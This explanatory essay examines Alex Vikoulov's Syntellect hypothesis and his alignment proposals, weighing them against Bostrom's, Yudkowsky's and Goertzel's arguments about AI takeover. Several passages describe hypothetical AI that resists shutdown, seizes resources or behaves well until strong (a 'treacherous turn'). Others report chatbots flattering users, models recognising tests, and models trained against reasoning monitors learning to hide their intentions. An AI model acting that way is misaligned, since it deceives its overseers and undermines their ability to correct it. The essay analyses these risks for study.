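# Alex Vikoulov on superintelligence, AI risk and alignment

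## Who is Alex Vikoulov, and why does he see AI as the next stage of human evolution?

Alex M. Vikoulov is a Russian-American futurist who expects humans and machines to merge into a single planetary mind, which he calls the Syntellect. He sees artificial intelligence (AI) as the next stage of an evolution that began with single cells. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile, *Alex M. Vikoulov*, he studied humanities at Tomsk State University, ran one of Russia's early hedge funds, moved to the United States in 1994 and earned degrees there in finance and economics. He now heads Ecstadelic Media Group, a public relations, digital media and publishing company in Burlingame, California. His main book, *The Syntellect Hypothesis: Five Paradigms of the Mind's Evolution*, came out in January 2019, with an expanded edition in 2020. A series of shorter e-books, *The Cybernetic Theory of Mind*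 (2022), covers the same ideas, and his 2026 book *SUPERALIGNMENT* is about making AI safe.

Vikoulov publishes his own books through Ecstadelic, which sells them in its web store, and the praise on its site is promotional. Vikoulov (2019), in *33 Crucial Terms Every Futurist, Transhumanist and Philosopher Should Know Going Forward*, a glossary of his coinages, himself calls the book in parts a "belletristic masterpiece". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Masterpiece* also calls it a masterpiece, but its writer wrote the book's foreword, so neither judgment is independent.

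Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion, which Vikoulov also calls the "Intelligence Supernova", is a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems create improved successors. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior fit human values and intentions.

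### How many minds become one

In *The Syntellect Emergence*, Vikoulov (2016) describes a "Global Brain" of billions of people, superintelligent machines and trillions of sensors, joined by information networks. The links are crude today but grow tighter over time. Under his Syntellect Hypothesis, the combined intellectual work of the parts eventually passes a threshold of complexity, and the whole network becomes one self-aware mind. Vikoulov calls this moment the Syntellect Emergence, or the Cybernetic Singularity, and expects the entire human-machine civilization to "feel like one nerve".

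He describes the change as a phase transition, a term from physics. Water freezes at a definite temperature, and a thermometer shows how close it is to freezing. Vikoulov's definition uses "intellectual synergy" in place of temperature but gives it no unit or threshold, so nobody can tell from the definition how close the world is to the transition.

He nonetheless presents the awakening as a testable prediction. In *Evolution of the Mind* (2016), Vikoulov writes that it is "only a matter of time" before the Global Brain wakes up, but he gives no deadline, so the prediction cannot be proved wrong. He expects the evidence to come from personal experience, as people talk to their AI assistants, find them indistinguishable from other conscious beings, and recognise in them the embodied Syntellect. But a convincing assistant is at most evidence about that assistant, and does not show whether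 the network of all people and machines has any experience of its own. Biologists who take the idea of a larger human organism seriously face a similar problem. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, acknowledges how hard it is to assess guesses about an entity that may not exist or has barely begun to.

In *The Coming New Global Mind*, Vikoulov (2016) imagines individuals joining gradually. They swallow tiny robots that connect the brain to the internet, which then serves as an "exocortex", an artificial outer layer of the brain. AI assistants learn their users thoroughly. Over decades, artificial parts replace neurons a few at a time, until the mind runs without a biological brain and no longer needs any one body. Vikoulov expects some trial and error but a largely seamless process. Gradual replacement is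 meant to preserve the same person, much as an adult is continuous with the five-year-old they once were, whereas a sudden scan might produce a copy while the original person dies. He includes a one-session upload only as a backup, to check that the physical and digital minds match.

Vikoulov is less clear about what survives the process. In *The Coming New Global Mind* he promises that "you'll always perceive yourself as an individual". In *Evolution of the Mind* he expects rigid personal identity to become obsolete and foresees a swift "pseudo-extinction" of *Homo sapiens*, with memories preserved. The two statements are compatible if only a sense of self and a stock of memories survive, which is much less than most people would want from a promise of survival.

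Vikoulov takes some of his dates from others. The glossary puts AGI and the first successful mind uploads at 2030, "as projected by some futurists". He thinks uploading could become a reality around 2035 and reach billions of people by mid-century. He expects the Syntellect to emerge around 2045 if the exponential trend in information technology continues. After that, he expects the Global Mind to govern civilization in place of any world government.

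In November 2016 he made a shorter-range forecast that people would be sharing fully immersive virtual-reality experiences a decade later, but they still mostly share text, pictures and video. This miss is little evidence about AGI, which depends on different technology, but it does count against his later dates for uploading, since replacing a living brain neuron by neuron is far harder than building a good headset.

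### Part of humanity, descendant or separate form of life

Vikoulov calls AI the next stage of human evolution, but he describes its relation to humanity in several different ways, sometimes within one text. *Evolution of the Mind* calls technology "a natural extension of us", as a web is of a spider, which makes AI part of humanity. Later, AGIs are humanity's "mind children", who grow up, become hard to understand or control, and look after those of their parents who choose to retire. Here AI is humanity's descendant, and his AGI Naturalization Protocol, a proposal to raise an AGI through a simulated human life, fits the same view. In the glossary's definition of the Syntellect, however, human and artificial minds are both components of a third entity.

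These claims have different consequences. A hand has no interests apart from its owner's. Children have interests of their own and take on only some of their parents' values. A separate species has no built-in tie to its neighbours and may compete with them for space and food. Vikoulov's advice to abandon the mindset of "US vs. THEM" makes much more sense if AI is like a hand than if it is like a rival species.

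His more recent writing moves towards the idea of AI as a separate species. *Artificial and Hybrid Superintelligence as a New Kingdom of Life* (Vikoulov, 2025), an essay of 29 November, opens with the claim that people are doing more than building tools. He writes that as AI approaches generality and begins to improve itself, they are witnessing the early emergence of a new kingdom of life, based on information architectures and "global cognition" rather than carbon. A kingdom is one of the broadest divisions of living things, such as animals, plants or fungi. Animals and fungi share an ancestor, but the purely artificial members of the new kingdom would be related to humans only in the sense that humans built them. The word "hybrid" in the title does leave room for merged beings. Still, this is the hardest of his formulations to reconcile with AI as a stage in *human* evolution.

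Two months later, Vikoulov presented AI mainly as a partner, rather than as a limb or a child. In a January 2026 post marking the seventh anniversary of his book *The Syntellect Hypothesis*, he wrote that AI had gone from a clever tool to a "cognitive co-actor" and that intelligence "doesn't merely grow, it integrates". He also described the Syntellect as a working hypothesis "under active experimental validation", but named no experiment.

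Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, offers a stricter standard for such claims by distinguishing two meanings of "integrates". In functional integration, a person and an AI reliably produce joint results. In cognitive integration, they also maintain shared representations of events over time, which both can use and revise and which stay tied to the person's goals. A driver may be helpless without a navigation system, but the system is still an external aid. Shi grades human-AI relations in five levels, from tool use to a shared cognitive architecture. Organising and retrieving information with AI is common today, stable two-way routines are emerging, and partial sharing of information is possible in some agents and workflows. Shi marks the top level as "not established". The spread of AI since 2019 therefore supports Vikoulov's claims about growing connection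 between humans and AI, but gives no sign yet of a common mind.

### Does the comparison with cells hold?

In his main analogy, Vikoulov argues that people and machines are becoming one planetary superorganism, just as single-celled life evolved into many-celled bodies. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 25 independent origins of multicellular life. How well the analogy applies to humans and AI depends on why cells cooperate.

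A body requires most of its cells to give up something that natural selection normally favours, which is leaving descendants of their own. Skin and muscle cells die with the body, and only eggs and sperm pass anything on. Howe and colleagues explain this through relatedness. A gene for helping others can spread when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in reproductive success, and *r* is the probability that the recipient carries the same gene by common descent. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the help must be worth more than twice what it costs. An animal that grows from one fertilised egg consists of clones, with *r* equal to 1 apart from new mutations. A muscle cell that leaves no offspring loses nothing genetically if it helps an egg cell with the same genes.

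The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* builds its body by gathering separate amoebae, whose average relatedness is 0.98. Some amoebae form a sterile stalk while others become spores. Even with relatedness this close to 1, selfish lineages that tend to become spores can spread. Howe and colleagues report that complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that form by clonal cell division.

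The experiment in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* supports the same conclusion. The researchers bred yeast that grows in clonal clusters and yeast that clumps together with other cells. Every day they selected first for fast growth and then for fast sinking, which favours large groups. Both kinds adapted, but the clonal yeast gained mainly from traits that helped the group survive, while the clumping yeast gained almost entirely from faster cell growth. Humanity and its machines are like the clumping yeast because they already exist separately and are coming together.

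Genetic sameness is only part of the explanation. Howe and colleagues stress that many animals reproduce by budding or splitting, without starting over from a single cell each time, and that laboratory strains of one flatworm have thrived this way for decades. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared many lineages and found no more cell types in organisms with a strict single-cell start than in those that split. But a flatworm's cells are still very close relatives. Between a human and an AI, *r* is zero, so the inequality fails for any cost, however large the benefit. The two might still cooperate for mutual gain, but this theory gives no reason to expect either to make sacrifices for the other.

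The analogy also offers people little comfort, because a body can stay healthy while any particular cell in it dies. Bodies constantly shed skin, surplus or infected cells destroy themselves for the good of the rest, and nearly all cells are replaceable. Vikoulov comes close to admitting the same about people in *The Coming New Global Mind*, where he describes wars, in which people die, as the Global Mind "having an internal dialogue".

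The origin of the complex cell fits his idea better. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes "fraternal" transitions, in which similar units stay together, as in animal bodies, from "egalitarian" ones, in which unlike partners combine. The complex cells that make up all animals and plants arose through an egalitarian transition, when two free-living microbes merged and one became the mitochondrion, which now supplies the cell with energy. A union of humans and AI would also be egalitarian. The partners would be bound by a shared reproductive fate instead of shared genes. When neither can leave offspring without the other, anything that ruins one also ruins the other.

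Rainey illustrates the principle with bacteria. Researchers mixed red and green strains, identical except for their fluorescent markers, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used each to seed two new wells. The mixtures survived after 35 rounds. When the researchers instead picked the 30 communities at random, the slightly faster-growing green strain took over every time. Selection from outside had kept two strains together that had no tendency to stay mixed. Rainey sees the human equivalent as a rule that every child receives a device carrying a copy of the parents' AI. Person and AI would then be inherited as a pair, and natural selection would act on the pair. Rainey thinks such a transition could happen soon, and worries that states or religious groups would tamper with the algorithms that parents pass on.

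Vikoulov's Syntellect lacks the conditions that make this work. Rainey's selection needs many pairs, some of which fail, but there is only one planetary mind. It leaves no offspring, so no process would weed out a version whose parts were at odds. Rainey's devices also pass on their contents only when people have children. An AI that builds its own successors, as in an intelligence explosion, doesn't depend on human reproduction, so it no longer shares our fate. Something else would have to replace shared genes as the bond. The obvious candidate is shared goals, which means that the AI would have to be aligned before people could trust the merger. Even a merger that lasts for ages can leave one partner with very little of what it brought. Mitochondria, for example, keep only remnants of their ancestors' DNA.

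### The metaphysics behind the optimism

Most of Vikoulov's forecasts, such as AGI by 2030, brains linked to the cloud, and uploading by mid-century, are claims about technology that events will prove right or wrong. He also holds two philosophical doctrines that no such event could confirm. The first is that mind is the basic stuff of reality. He believes that each nervous system filters a single universal consciousness into an individual mind, and that any sufficiently integrated network, including an AGI, could do the same. The second is that evolution is drawn towards a goal, which he calls the Omega Point. He takes the term from the theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who used it for a final state of maximum complexity and connection.

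Vikoulov's optimism depends on both the Omega Point and the doctrine that one consciousness is present in every brain and every suitable machine. If that doctrine is true, an uploaded mind is certainly a conscious being, and replacing *Homo sapiens* with digital minds loses nothing essential. Without it, whether uploaded minds would feel anything is an open question, and he has no basis for calling the replacement a "pseudo-extinction". The Omega Point allows him to call the Syntellect a "cosmic necessity" and to describe the tendency towards higher order as "stronger than the human race itself".

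Ordinary evolutionary theory contains no such pull. It explains change through variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success, which produce tumours as readily as brains. Someone who accepts all of Vikoulov's dates but neither of his doctrines would expect very powerful machines without being able to predict from those dates how the machines will treat people.

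## How does he answer the fear of an AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. Vikoulov answers that people and machines will become one mind, so there will be no separate humanity for the machines to defeat. He accepts that the transition is dangerous but says little about the specific reasons others give for expecting a takeover.

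### The argument he has to answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in a review essay with the same main title, found that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had voiced nearly all its core ideas before Bostrom or at about the same time. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has four premises, which one example can illustrate. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Any other hard problem would illustrate the premises equally well.

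**The orthogonality thesis** is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The mathematical AI could understand human morality perfectly and still care only about its proof. Greater intelligence would help it reach that goal without giving it a reason to adopt a kinder one. The thesis implies that a highly intelligent mind need not be good, but it does not show that bad goals are likely.

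**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. More computers and electricity would help the AI find its proof. It would fail if someone switched it off or changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. Muehlhauser and Bostrom conclude that such a machine would take the resources people live on. It would also correctly recognise that people object and treat them as a threat to its work, even if it hated no one.

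**A decisive advantage** for the first superintelligence would turn this conflict into a takeover. Bostrom thinks AI could go from human level to far beyond it within years, and in his fastest scenario within minutes, hours or days. The leading system might then be strong enough to overrule everyone else. He also warns of a "treacherous turn". A weak AI has reason to cooperate whatever its goals, because rebellion would fail, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong.

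**The training problem** is the main addition by Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that developers cannot choose an AI's goals with present methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than programming its goals directly, so it ends up with whatever internal drives happen to produce good scores. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, introduces this as a problem of "alien drives" in systems that people have "grown" rather than "crafted". In human evolution, similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex rather than for descendants as such, and they later invented contraception. AI companies have already met a mild form of the problem. Some trained chatbots on human ratings, which rewarded agreeableness more than sincerity, and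 the chatbots began flattering users.

The premises depend on one another. Orthogonality means that a superintelligence could be indifferent to people, and the training problem makes that indifference hard to avoid. Instrumental convergence explains why the indifference would be deadly, and a decisive advantage for the superintelligence would leave people no second chance.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), rejected an earlier version of Yudkowsky's conclusion. He found "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry about AGI, because no creature or group is automatically nice. He thought some AIs might be dangerous, but only because many governments will build hostile ones on purpose, and this scared him no more than the hostile governments that already exist. But governments need soldiers and taxpayers, and rival governments can resist them. A superintelligence with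 a decisive advantage would face neither limit, so Caplan's comparison works only if no AI would gain such an advantage.

### An "existential opportunity"

In an overview of *The Syntellect Hypothesis* that he updated in April 2020, Vikoulov promises to explain "how to create benevolent AI and mitigate existential threats" during the transition, and why people must soon "abandon the mindset of 'US vs. THEM'". He calls the transition an "existential opportunity for humanity to transcend all conceivable limitations". He accepts that it is risky but presents it as a passage to a better state, unlike Bostrom, who describes a conflict that humanity could lose.

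Vikoulov's estimate of the risk has varied. In *Evolution of the Mind* (2016), he wrote that the opportunities "outweigh existential risks", which he considered severely "overblown" for populist or "fear-for-profit" reasons. The tone is much more serious ten years later in the publisher's description of *SUPERALIGNMENT* on EcstadelicNET, his company's site, which places humanity "at a crossroads between existential risk and unprecedented opportunity". Whether people profit from the warnings has no bearing on whether the warnings are true, and Vikoulov himself sells books about the opportunity.

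The size of the opportunity doesn't settle the matter either, because Bostrom also believes in it. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. By 2001 he was warning that machine intelligence and nanotechnology could interfere with humanity's rise to a transhuman future. On this view, extinction is so bad partly because it would prevent everything Vikoulov hopes for. A greater opportunity is then a reason for more care, unless waiting would mean losing it.

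People now alive might miss the benefits of AGI if it is delayed. Goertzel points out that he will probably live to enjoy a beneficial AGI if it arrives in 2030, but not if it arrives in 2300, while the delay may matter little to humanity as a whole. Someone who expects AI to make him immortal therefore has a strong personal reason to want it soon. Vikoulov, however, presents AI as an opportunity for humanity, which can wait longer than any one person can.

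### Which premises does he dispute?

Neither *Evolution of the Mind* nor the 2020 overview replies to Bostrom or Yudkowsky by name, but both essays contain statements relevant to the premises behind the fear of an AI takeover.

Vikoulov largely accepts that a superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. In *Evolution of the Mind* he describes one that keeps upgrading itself and advances "at an incomprehensible rate", which would end the human era. But he disagrees about who would hold the power, and quotes Francis Heylighen of the Global Brain Institute, who expects superhuman intelligence to be spread across all people and artifacts rather than centralised in one AI system. If so, no single machine could seize control from everyone else. However, the Syntellect would also have no rival on Earth. Vikoulov expects it to solve most of today's hardest problems and "closely monitor us for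 our own sake". It would hold as much concentrated power as Bostrom fears, and Vikoulov simply assumes that it will be benevolent.

He does not discuss the orthogonality thesis, though his forecasts conflict with the worry behind it. He expects AGIs to return people's affection with unconditional "algorithmic love", and has "no doubt whatsoever" that this would be real love. He does not explain how intelligence would produce it. His belief in one universal consciousness does not explain it either, because on that view all human beings already share this consciousness, and they still fight wars. Later in the same essay he tells readers not to "ascribe anthropomorphic qualities to our posthuman descendants", which, if it is good advice, must apply to love as well.

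Vikoulov concedes more to the argument from instrumental convergence than he seems to notice. He predicts that after the Singularity "structures with higher survival abilities will persist" and that those better at growing will spread. He gets there by asking what would be left after a period of selection, but the result is similar to the one Bostrom reaches by asking what a rational agent would do. Vikoulov adds that nothing stable will last long in such a fast-changing world, so structures will survive mainly by constantly transforming themselves. Such a system might not defend its present goals, but it would still need energy and matter. He does not explain what would stop the fastest-growing structures from taking what ordinary people need.

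Vikoulov doesn't directly answer the training problem in these essays, though he grants part of it when he expects humanity's "mind children" to outgrow human understanding and control. He compares this to a generation gap, with humans as the puzzled and frightened conservative parents. Real parents can tolerate such a gap because their children inherit human nature, including a capacity for affection, whereas an AI has only what its design and training have given it. In his November 2025 essay on AI as a new kingdom of life, he stresses AI's "self-organizing cybernetic complexity", which is closer to Soares's picture of something grown than to a machine built to a plan. An answer to the training problem therefore has to come from his proposals for giving an AI good values, including the three approaches in *SUPERALIGNMENT*.

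### Does the merger bring safety or depend on it?

Vikoulov's advice to drop "US vs. THEM" would make sense once people and AI had merged, but his own dates put AGI about two decades before mass uploading. In between, most humans would live beside AGIs as separate beings, so "us" and "them" would be accurate, and an intelligence explosion could happen at any time. A friendlier attitude might still help if an AI's hostility came from fear of its makers, but it wouldn't help with the mathematical AI, which would need the electricity regardless of people's attitude.

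The merger could protect people if it kept pace with AI from the start. If every advance in machine intelligence also made connected people more intelligent, no AI would gain a decisive advantage over them. In 2016 Vikoulov cited expert estimates that people might have "Cloud-connected hybrid brains" by 2030. By 2025, however, AI systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Brain implants are still experimental devices that let a small number of paralysed people operate computers, so the merger would have to catch up from far behind.

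If superintelligence arrives before humans merge with AI, it will probably design and run the links to human brains. Access to billions of brains would make a takeover easier for a misaligned AI. The merger would therefore depend on AI already being safe, so Vikoulov cannot use his forecast of it as evidence that AI will be safe.

### Would the merged people have survived?

If the merger does happen, Bostrom and Yudkowsky could both count an upload as survival, provided it kept the person's mind, attachments and power to choose. Bostrom, as a transhumanist, does not require people to keep their biological bodies, and neither does Yudkowsky. They fear the loss of human beings together with what human beings value.

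Vikoulov answers the fear by appealing to continuity of subjective experience. He describes the change as a series of "pseudo-deaths" that leave memories intact. In *Evolution of the Mind* he promises that individuality will become "super-personalized", and that people will keep their best qualities and lose only fear and other "ego-based emotions". He also writes there that the process will "always result in the loss of original identity".

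One of Bostrom's examples shows that continuity of experience is too weak a test of survival. An AI with the goal of making people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Their experience could continue without a break, they could keep their memories, and they would no longer feel afraid, so by Vikoulov's standard they have survived. Bostrom considers this a catastrophe because the AI has achieved its goal as worded but destroyed nearly everything people meant by it. To rule out such a case, Vikoulov would have to add that people keep control over how their minds change. He does not say who would decide which emotions count as "ego-based", or whether anyone could refuse to give them up.

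People who stay outside the merger would be in an even weaker position. Vikoulov expects some of them to retire under the AGIs' care, where they would depend entirely on the AGIs' goodwill, which is what is in dispute.

### Goertzel's more detailed reply

Vikoulov lists Goertzel among the "luminaries" of the transhumanist movement, and the two share many hopes for AGI. But Goertzel makes his own arguments directly against Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He accepts that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, and that their course will be hard to predict. He also agrees that an AGI that starts with human-friendly goals will probably drift away from them if it can modify itself freely. He only partly accepts that it will end up with goals alien to human values, and he doubts that this would lead to human extinction.

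Goertzel objects that the orthogonality thesis only describes what is possible "in principle". He points out that physics also allows a person's head to reassemble itself spontaneously into a three-headed robot chicken, and nobody worries about that. He adds that minds have no single scale of intelligence, and that some kinds of mind may suit some goals better than others. He is concerned with which goals real AGIs are likely to have. He argues that they will not be random picks from all possible minds, because people will build, teach and work with them.

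This is a good reply to anyone who infers danger from orthogonality alone, but it is weaker against the training problem. Goertzel assumes that human teaching will push an AI's goals in a broadly human direction, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot tell which goals their teaching has produced.

He finds instrumental convergence too vague to be useful. Bostrom says that a "broad spectrum" of agents would pursue the same intermediate goals, but nobody knows whether that means 90 per cent of likely minds or 0.01 per cent. Goertzel suspects that people are projecting their own drives, like a dog that assumes a super-dog would mainly want meat, sex and a field to run in.

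Goertzel also argues that self-preservation is not a universal drive. In his example, two AGIs compete. System A may create any successor it can design, while system B accepts only successors that continue its own identity. A has more designs to choose from, so its successors will probably be stronger. Competition would then favour systems that care little about preserving themselves or their goals. Vikoulov's remarks on constant self-transformation suggest the same conclusion, but Goertzel gives a reason for it.

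The argument counters the drive for self-preservation but not the drive to acquire resources. A system whose goal is the most powerful possible successor needs computers and energy, as the mathematical AI does. Goertzel doubts that AGIs will compete in this simple way, and he expects advanced technology to create an abundance that changes their goals. They might find some "alternative playground" and leave people alone. He admits we cannot know this, so it gives no assurance of safety.

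Goertzel thinks the treacherous turn is possible but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experimenting on AIs below human level to learn when they turn on their makers and whether a good relationship makes this less common. Such tests could reveal a problem early but could not rule one out, since Bostrom's theory also predicts that a weak AI will behave well.

He makes a stronger point about goals that go wrong when an AI takes them literally. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into constant grins. Goertzel replies that this is a problem for AIs built to maximise an explicit formula, and that a different kind of AI could absorb complex human values by interacting with people. Today's chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and feedback, are considerable evidence for his view. But he concedes that such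 an AI "could still learn the wrong lessons", and Yudkowsky and Soares now base their case on that possibility.

Goertzel's broadest complaint is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that disaster is possible but write as if it were probable. Bostrom calls a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" when, in Goertzel's view, he has shown only that doom is plausible. Goertzel is right about the difference, but a plausible risk of extinction is enough to justify serious precautions. He also argues that AGI could protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology. This argument supports Vikoulov's talk of opportunity better than Vikoulov himself does, because it means that delaying AGI could also lead to deaths.

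Goertzel does not conclude that people can leave the outcome to evolution. *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, is a guide to writing a worldwide constitution for benevolent AGI. Writing one would be pointless if intelligence alone made AGI benevolent.

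## How does he propose to align a superintelligence?

Vikoulov's central proposal is the AGI Naturalization Protocol, under which a new AGI lives through a simulated human life and takes its values from the experience. In his 2019 glossary, he describes a "human life simulation training program" that gives the AGI a value system, ethics, morality and "generally civilized manners", so that it will serve society's best interests as a self-aware agent. He refers readers to a longer essay, *How to Create Friendly AI and Survive the Coming Intelligence Explosion*. The idea predates his 2026 book on alignment by more than six years.

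The idea is attractive because nobody has managed to write human morality down as a complete set of rules, yet most children learn a workable version by living among other people. If an AGI could do the same, its developers would not need to specify its values.

### Three approaches instead of one

The book *SUPERALIGNMENT*, published on 22 February 2026, places the protocol in a larger framework. OpenAI popularized the term in July 2023, when it set up a research team of that name. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (2025) quotes a definition of superalignment as "the process of supervising, controlling, and governing" superintelligent systems so that they stay aligned with human values and goals.

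Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with OpenAI's team, argues in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, that current alignment techniques will not scale to superhuman systems. Developers correct today's models largely by judging their answers, and they cannot judge work they do not understand. If a model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code contained a back door. Aschenbrenner is not a pessimist, however, and thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI.

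An upbringing might avoid this difficulty, because people would shape the AGI's character while they could still understand what it was doing. In *Superalignment*, Vikoulov adds two more approaches. The book's publisher, Ecstadelic Media Group, calls the three ethical-emotional, control-based and merge-based alignment and describes them as "converging strategies", so he intends them to work together. This account of the book relies on the publisher's descriptions, which give the aim of each approach but no engineering detail.

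### Ethical-emotional alignment

In the first, bottom-up approach, the AGI develops morally as a person does, through what Vikoulov calls simulated lifetimes, virtual brain architectures, experiential learning and "moral ontogenesis" (the growth of a moral sense within one individual). The Naturalization Protocol is part of this approach, and the book's description presents it as central to the book.

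The approach assumes that a human life produces human values in whatever mind lives it. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a reason to doubt this in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: two paths forward*. In his model, much of the brain starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives that make some experiences feel good and others bad. What a person learns to want therefore depends on both innate drives and experience.

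Most children find it unpleasant when they hit a friend and the friend cries, and over many such episodes they come to care about not hurting people. A mind without that reaction would learn only that hitting makes people cry. It could grow up with perfect manners and an excellent understanding of human feelings, but no concern for them.

Byrnes therefore starts with the drives. On what he calls the "social-instinct AGI" path, researchers would first learn how the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions work, then presumably edit them and install them in the AGI. Only then could an upbringing shape the AGI as it shapes a child. Byrnes admits that this part of his work is near "the outer edges of what I (think I) know", so it is a research direction, and nobody has a working method.

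Vikoulov's "virtual brain architectures" might supply what Byrnes asks for. A faithful copy of a whole human brain would include the hypothalamus and brainstem, and an AI with such a brain would presumably feel something when a friend cried. But then the copied drives would account for much of what Vikoulov credits to the simulated life. A faithful copy would also bring jealousy, ambition and the fear of death, so developers would probably edit it. They would then have to decide which drives to keep, which is part of the task that the simulated upbringing was supposed to spare them.

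Today's chatbots lend some support to Goertzel's view of how an AI might learn values, and they also complicate Byrnes's argument, because they discuss right and wrong much as a thoughtful person would despite having no hypothalamus. They offer less support for Vikoulov's method, since they learned to do this by imitating human writing, without a childhood. Sounding thoughtful also doesn't prove that a system will act well when it could gain from acting badly.

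### Would the AGI know that its life was a simulation?

The upbringing also has to work on an AGI that may recognise it as a test. Such an AGI could behave well until the test ended, regardless of its goals.

Jacob Cannell (2022) worked out a similar plan in much more detail, designed around this danger, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. His AGIs grow up in closed simulated worlds while human judges watch from outside. Information generally flows only outwards. The agents do not know that anyone is judging them and never receive the verdicts as a reward, so they get no practice at pleasing the judges. The judges can search the agents' thoughts as well as their actions, and compare the two. The designers also limit what the agents can know.

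That last condition is hard to reconcile with Vikoulov's aims. He wants an AGI that can function in society, and an ordinary modern life would teach it about computers, AI laboratories and safety tests, and perhaps about the Naturalization Protocol itself. The designers could instead raise it in a simulated medieval village, but good conduct there would be weaker evidence of how it would handle a power grid or a laboratory.

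Current AI systems show some ability to tell when they are being tested, and some write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. They do this in ordinary evaluations, which are short and often artificial, so this does not show that a model could recognise that its entire life was simulated. A model that recognises a test also may not cheat on it. But the ability is a problem for Vikoulov's plan, because the simulation would have to convince a mind that might become more perceptive than the people who built it.

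Vikoulov's own philosophy makes the problem worse. In the glossary he defends "Digital Pantheism", an argument that certain features of reality show it to be "a computational simulation of a special emergent kind". If he can conclude this about his own world from the inside, a superintelligence in a simulation made by programmers could presumably do the same.

One could reply that the deception is unnecessary. Developers could tell the AGI that its early life is a simulation, much as adults tell children that school prepares them for later life. Children know that their parents are watching and still become decent people. This would be more honest, but it would remove Cannell's protection against an agent that behaves well only because it knows it is being judged. It would also work only if the AGI already had drives that made it care about the people it meets in the simulation, so Byrnes's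 problem would have to be solved first.

### What the simulated life would cost the one who lived it

Vikoulov expects the AGI to be self-aware, so he also has to consider how the protocol would affect it. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. The protocol is meant to avoid the first danger but risks the second. A realistic human life includes illness, grief and death. If the AGI is conscious, its designers would be putting it through all of these, possibly over several lifetimes, and perhaps lying to it throughout.

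If they left the suffering out, the protocol might not teach what it is supposed to teach, because a good deal of human compassion seems to come from having been hurt. Vikoulov cannot dismiss the worry about suffering by doubting that AI can be conscious, because he believes that any sufficiently integrated network could have a mind.

Even an AGI that finished the programme kind and honest would then have to become a superintelligence, and no human life prepares anyone for that. Human decency developed among beings of roughly equal strength who need one another and cannot rewrite their own feelings. A person who finds compassion inconvenient is more or less stuck with it, whereas a self-improving AGI could remove it. It might choose not to, since a compassionate mind would have reason to protect its compassion. But its new abilities would also let it reinterpret its values in ways that neither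 it nor its teachers had foreseen. The effects of the upbringing would have to last through changes much larger than those between childhood and adulthood, and Vikoulov's other two approaches would have to cover the case where they do not.

### Control-based alignment

The second approach works from the top down, through what the publisher's description of *Superalignment* calls "control mechanisms", without naming any. In AI safety generally, the term covers measures such as restricting an AI's access to the internet, monitoring its reasoning and actions, requiring human approval for important steps and keeping the ability to shut it down. These measures all depend on people being able to restrain a system more capable than they are, or at least to notice that it needs restraining.

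Control fits awkwardly with Vikoulov's wish to end the opposition between humans and machines. Someone who installs an off switch expects that the machine's goals may one day conflict with its makers' goals, and this is the "US vs. THEM" outlook he asks people to give up. The same tension appears in the book's description, which lists control among the three approaches but also presents the Naturalization Protocol as an alternative to attempts to "cage superintelligence through restrictive constraints".

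The two positions are compatible if control is temporary. Parents put a gate across the stairs without regarding the toddler as an enemy, and they remove it once the child can manage the steps. Developers could likewise restrict a young AGI and relax the restrictions as it matured. This is probably the most sympathetic way to combine the first two approaches. Control would limit the damage while nobody yet knows whether the upbringing has worked.

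The developers must still decide when to take the gate down. A parent can see whether a child climbs safely, but the developers would have to judge the AGI's motives, and an AGI with bad motives would have good reason to appear ready. Monitoring its thoughts would help if the monitors were reliable. But experiments on current models show that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions rather than abandon them.

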